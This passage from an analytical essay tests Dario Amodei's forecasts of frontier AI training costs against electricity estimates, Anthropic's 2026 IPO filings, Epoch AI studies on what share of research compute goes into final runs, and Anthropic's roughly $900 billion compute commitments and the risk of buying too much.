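Electricity and site staff are a fairly small part of the cost of a training run. In an example from Epoch AI's database, a data center's annual operating cost, including energy, labor, maintenance, water and taxes, is about 2.4 percent of its capital cost. Over 100 days, that adds roughly 12 percent to the cost of the run. This excludes the salaries of the researchers who design the model.

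Rent makes the largest difference. In the invented example near the start, a 100-day run cost 12 percent of the cluster's price, because rent must also cover financing, idle periods and the owner's profit. Amodei used rental time when he explained his forecasts to Klein, and Anthropic rents from Amazon. The true percentage depends on private contracts, and a customer that commits to a whole campus for years presumably pays less than the going hourly rate. The starting case is closer to the chip owner's cost for the run, while the last row is closer to the cost of renting the chips on the open market.

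On the starting assumptions, the cost of the final run reaches $10 billion in 2028. At market rents, the 2027 run would already cost close to $10 billion. Amodei had told Klein to expect $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, so the electricity estimates put the $10 billion run one to two years later than the interviews did.

Anthropic's power estimates fit Amodei's prediction of a $100 billion cluster by 2027 rather better. At Epoch's rate, $100 billion buys 2.6 GW, a little more than Anthropic expected to use for a run in 2027 and much less than it expected to use in 2028. Epoch projects that New Carlisle will still be worth less than $75 billion in early 2028, which is behind Amodei's schedule.

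The pace is also slower than the tenfold yearly rise in spending that Amodei described in March 2025. Going from 2 GW to 5 GW is a 2.5-fold increase. Epoch finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed, so the cost of a run would grow by about the same factor. Computing power would grow faster, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch expects the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle, with Trainium3 chips, to provide about 40 percent more computing per megawatt than the first 16.

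On the starting assumptions, a final run costing $100 billion would need 48 GW for 100 days, nearly all the power Anthropic expected the American AI industry to require in 2028. Even at market rents, it would need about 22 GW, as much as Anthropic had allowed for training by all the frontier developers combined.

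## The predictions compared with spending by late 2026

For years, outsiders had to estimate Anthropic's spending from leaks, permits and satellite images. In autumn 2026, the company published its accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, covered the first half of the year, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. The compute and infrastructure expense in these accounts includes both training and inference, so it is an upper limit on what Anthropic can have spent on any one model.

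### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It was $9.863 billion in the third quarter alone, bringing the nine-month total to $18.808 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. In November, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared the latest annual rate of close to $40 billion with the $433 million Anthropic spent in 2023, and put the growth at 4x a year.

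That is very fast, but slower than Amodei's tenfold steps. Two such steps from $433 million would have taken the bill to $43 billion in 2025. Anthropic's spending came close to that annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, about a year later.

Higher prices explain some of the latest jump. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion of the third quarter's computing (about half of the bill) came from short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than the company's multi-year ones.

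If the company's spending on all its computing keeps growing 4x a year, it will total about $100 billion over the 12 months to September 2027. That would roughly match Amodei's schedule, although his prediction was about models and clusters.

Most of Anthropic's computing spending goes into research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimated serving customers took less than a third of the $8.9 billion it spent on computing in the first half of the year. That leaves at least $6 billion for developing models. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives a consistent figure of $2.4 billion for serving customers. It also gives $9.7 billion for research computing, which is more than the company spent on all computing and probably includes salaries and other research costs.

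### How much one run can have cost

All of Anthropic's computing in the first nine months of 2026 cost $18.8 billion, so no training run it paid for in that period can have cost anywhere near $100 billion. A $10 billion run would have taken 53 percent of the total. If two thirds of the total went to research, as in the first half of the year, the run would have taken about 80 percent of the research share and left little for experiments.

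A run could have started in 2025, but including that year's spending barely raises the limit. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by the news site The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on computing for inference in 2025. Adding both to the 2026 figure gives about $25.6 billion for all of the company's computing over 21 months.

The true cost of a run is probably far below these limits. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study from March, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what share of three companies' research compute went into the final runs of released models. The share was 9.6 percent at OpenAI in 2024. It was 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had just published accounts for their stock offerings.

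| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of all final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took research spending from the accounts and matched each period to models released a quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release. They then estimated how many calculations each model's training had needed, divided that by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, and multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price to get the cost in dollars. They assumed that chips ran at 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed in pretraining and rented for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

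For example, a run of 3 × 10^24 calculations takes about 3.4 million chip-hours on chips that have a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 calculations per second and run at 25 percent of it. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $6.7 million.

The Chinese results are rough. One video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost MiniMax from $5 million to $51 million to train, and leaving out the Hailuo models cuts MiniMax's share to about 12 percent. Z.ai's accounts may understate its research computing, because they separate out only the services it bought from other companies. The article gives two assumptions for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent of a chip's top speed in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Halving the speed doubles the estimated cost, so the discrepancy could matter for models that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

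Epoch AI used different evidence for its OpenAI estimate. It estimated the cost of the final training run for GPT-4.5, the largest model in the sample, from the size of the cluster, the length of the run and the price of chip time. According to a summary by Aigazine, that run cost about $400 million, and OpenAI's other final runs cost another $80 million.

If two thirds of the $18.8 billion went to research, applying the range of 9.6 to 22.6 percent to Anthropic puts its spending on final runs at roughly $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion over nine months of 2026. Anthropic released several models in that time, so the most expensive one presumably cost less than the total. The estimate could be too low if Anthropic puts an unusually large share of its research budget into final runs, but even half of that budget would be only about $6.3 billion for all the models.

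Another company may have paid for a larger run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for all of 2025 was about $9 billion, so OpenAI probably did not spend $10 billion on a single run that year. Google's spending is harder to estimate because it trains on its own chips in its own data centers.

### A slower forecast from 2024

A more conservative forecast came out in May 2024, a month after the Klein interview. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had risen 2.4x a year since 2016 (95 percent confidence interval 2.0x to 3.1x). The estimate uses amortized costs, which charge a run only for the part of the chips' working life that it uses up.

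The table extends their trend from Amodei's own starting point of $100 million in 2023. The ranges come from the confidence interval.

| Year | Amodei's forecasts | 2.4x trend from $100 million | Evidence on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $1 billion | $240 million ($200 to $310 million) | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| 2025 | Several billion dollars, perhaps $10 billion | $580 million ($400 to $960 million) | GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5 |
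| 2026 | $5 to $10 billion, perhaps more | $1.4 billion ($0.8 to $3.0 billion) | Roughly $1.2 to $2.8 billion for all of Anthropic's final runs in nine months |
| 2027 | $100 billion, for a cluster | $3.3 billion ($1.6 to $9.2 billion) | None yet |

The slower trend has predicted the cost of final runs more accurately. GPT-4.5 came out in early 2025, so it belongs to the generation that Amodei told Klein would cost closer to $1 billion, but Epoch estimates that it cost less than half that. The gap is wider in 2025 and 2026, though the 2026 evidence relies on applying proportions from other companies.

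Amodei's forecasts look much better as predictions of spending on research compute. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024 and was on course to spend $9 billion in 2025, close to the "several billion, perhaps $10 billion" he had predicted for a model. Anthropic probably spent more than $10 billion on it in the first nine months of 2026. But the most natural reading of the figures he gave Klein is that they are the costs of final runs, which leave out a year of experiments. A company can also spend more on research while its largest final run gets smaller, as OpenAI did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

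For clusters, the best evidence is still New Carlisle, which remains well short of $100 billion.

### What the $900 billion of commitments covers

The largest figures in the prospectus are for future spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November put Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest runs from 2031 to 2045.

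Earlier press reports gave much lower totals, partly because the October filing left the overall figure blank. Journalists added up different items. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) added $417 billion of contracts starting in 2026 or 2027 to $125 to $150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion with leased chips. Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, put the total at roughly $800 billion.

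| Report | Date | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn | 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases |
| Forlini | 26 October | $542 to $567 billion | Two groups of contracts, by starting date |
| Kahn | 26 October | Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| Mowshowitz | 28 October | Roughly $800 billion | Computing commitments |
| Rijo | 3 November | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total in the first amendment |
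| EconoTimes | 14 November | $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total in the second amendment |

Anthropic was also signing new contracts and enlarging old ones. Rijo reports that the company's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the October filing and the first amendment.

These totals cover inference as well as research, and Anthropic may have to pay for some capacity even if it leaves the chips idle, so they are not training costs. The commitments up to 2030 average about $106 billion a year. If two thirds of that went to research, and final runs took the same shares of research spending as before, $7 to $16 billion a year would go into released models. That would be enough for a $10 billion run at some point in the next few years, but far too little for a $100 billion one.

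### Amodei on the risk of buying too much

Amodei has become more openly cautious about spending since his early forecasts. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said that Anthropic must order computing years ahead without knowing how much it will earn from it, according to EconoTimes. The company may lose customers to competitors if it buys too little, or be unable to pay if it buys too much. He said it therefore plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. That month he told Fortune (2026) that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

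In February 2026, Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic could go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027 and its growth came a year late.

For example, suppose a company's revenue is running at $10 billion a year at the end of 2025 and is expected to grow tenfold annually, reaching $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. The company therefore signs contracts for $1 trillion a year of computing from the end of 2027. If growth then slips by a year, revenue is only $100 billion a year when payments begin, and the company loses $75 billion a month. At that rate, Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and available credit, which Sacra puts at $146.6 billion in September 2026, would last about two months. Growth of 5x a year instead of 10x would be almost as bad, since revenue would reach only $250 billion a year, leaving a shortfall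 of $750 billion a year.

Anthropic's revenue was still ahead of the tenfold path in October 2026, but its growth had slowed sharply since July. Sacra estimates that annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion in July and $80 billion in October. Growth since July works out to about 2.3x a year, and at that pace revenue would not reach $1 trillion until late 2029. Unless growth picked up again, a $1 trillion order for 2027 would very likely have ruined the company. The $70.7 billion actually due over the next year is about a fourteenth of that amount.

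But caution also cost Anthropic money. Parekh's *AI* quotes Amodei as hoping that "80-times growth" would not continue because it was "too hard to handle". Anthropic was then short of computing and had just agreed to take all the capacity of a SpaceX data center in Memphis. Its expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter are what one would expect from a company that grew faster than it had planned. Anthropic gave those contracts and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as the two main reasons for its operating loss of $567 million that quarter, which followed a profit of $974 million in the second.

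In June, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, connected the share offering with training costs. She said that training frontier models and serving them at scale takes a great deal of money, and that public markets are well suited to providing it, according to Tokenfeed. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

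That autumn Dario Amodei also wrote essays in favor of pacing AI development, which could in principle reduce the need for computing but has not reduced Anthropic's orders so far. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's commitments grew by $5.5 billion between the amendments of 2 and 10 November.

### Whether the commitments are reckless

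Kahn sees a mismatch between what Anthropic has promised to pay and what its customers have promised to pay Anthropic. Anthropic owes much of the money regardless of how much computing it uses, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra's figures, customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue at the end of September, about a fifth of what Anthropic must pay over the following year. The five largest customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it must grow quickly to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to fall.

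Critics had worried about Anthropic's finances before. *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, an investigation by the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reported that the company had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of 2025, against estimated revenue of $2.55 billion. The accounts later showed revenue of $2.545 billion for those months and computing costs of $4.381 billion across all suppliers, so Anthropic earned 58 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

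A year later it earned $1.77 per dollar over the same nine months. Its revenue had grown thirteenfold, and its computing bill a little over fourfold. Other companies' customers were spending more too. Epoch AI (2026) found that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and that, in the first half of the year, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

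This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic can't pay its bills in the near term. Its cash and investments would cover the next year's commitments almost twice, even without the money from the share sale. Paying its bills through 2030 depends on further growth, but far less than another tenfold rise. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing. To keep that ratio while paying $106 billion a year, it would need average annual revenue of about $183 billion, or 2.3 times its October rate.

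The ratio had fallen from $2.08 in the second quarter, though, and revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in that quarter to 47 percent in the next. Competition could also force Anthropic to cut its prices further. By its own estimate, price cuts had already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

Suppliers have taken on some of the risk. Forlini reports potential financing of $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Epoch AI found that institutional investors appear willing to lend against Anthropic's long-term promises to pay if established companies like these back part of the debt. This backing makes the commitments easier to finance, but Anthropic's suppliers would bear some of the losses if customers bought less than expected.
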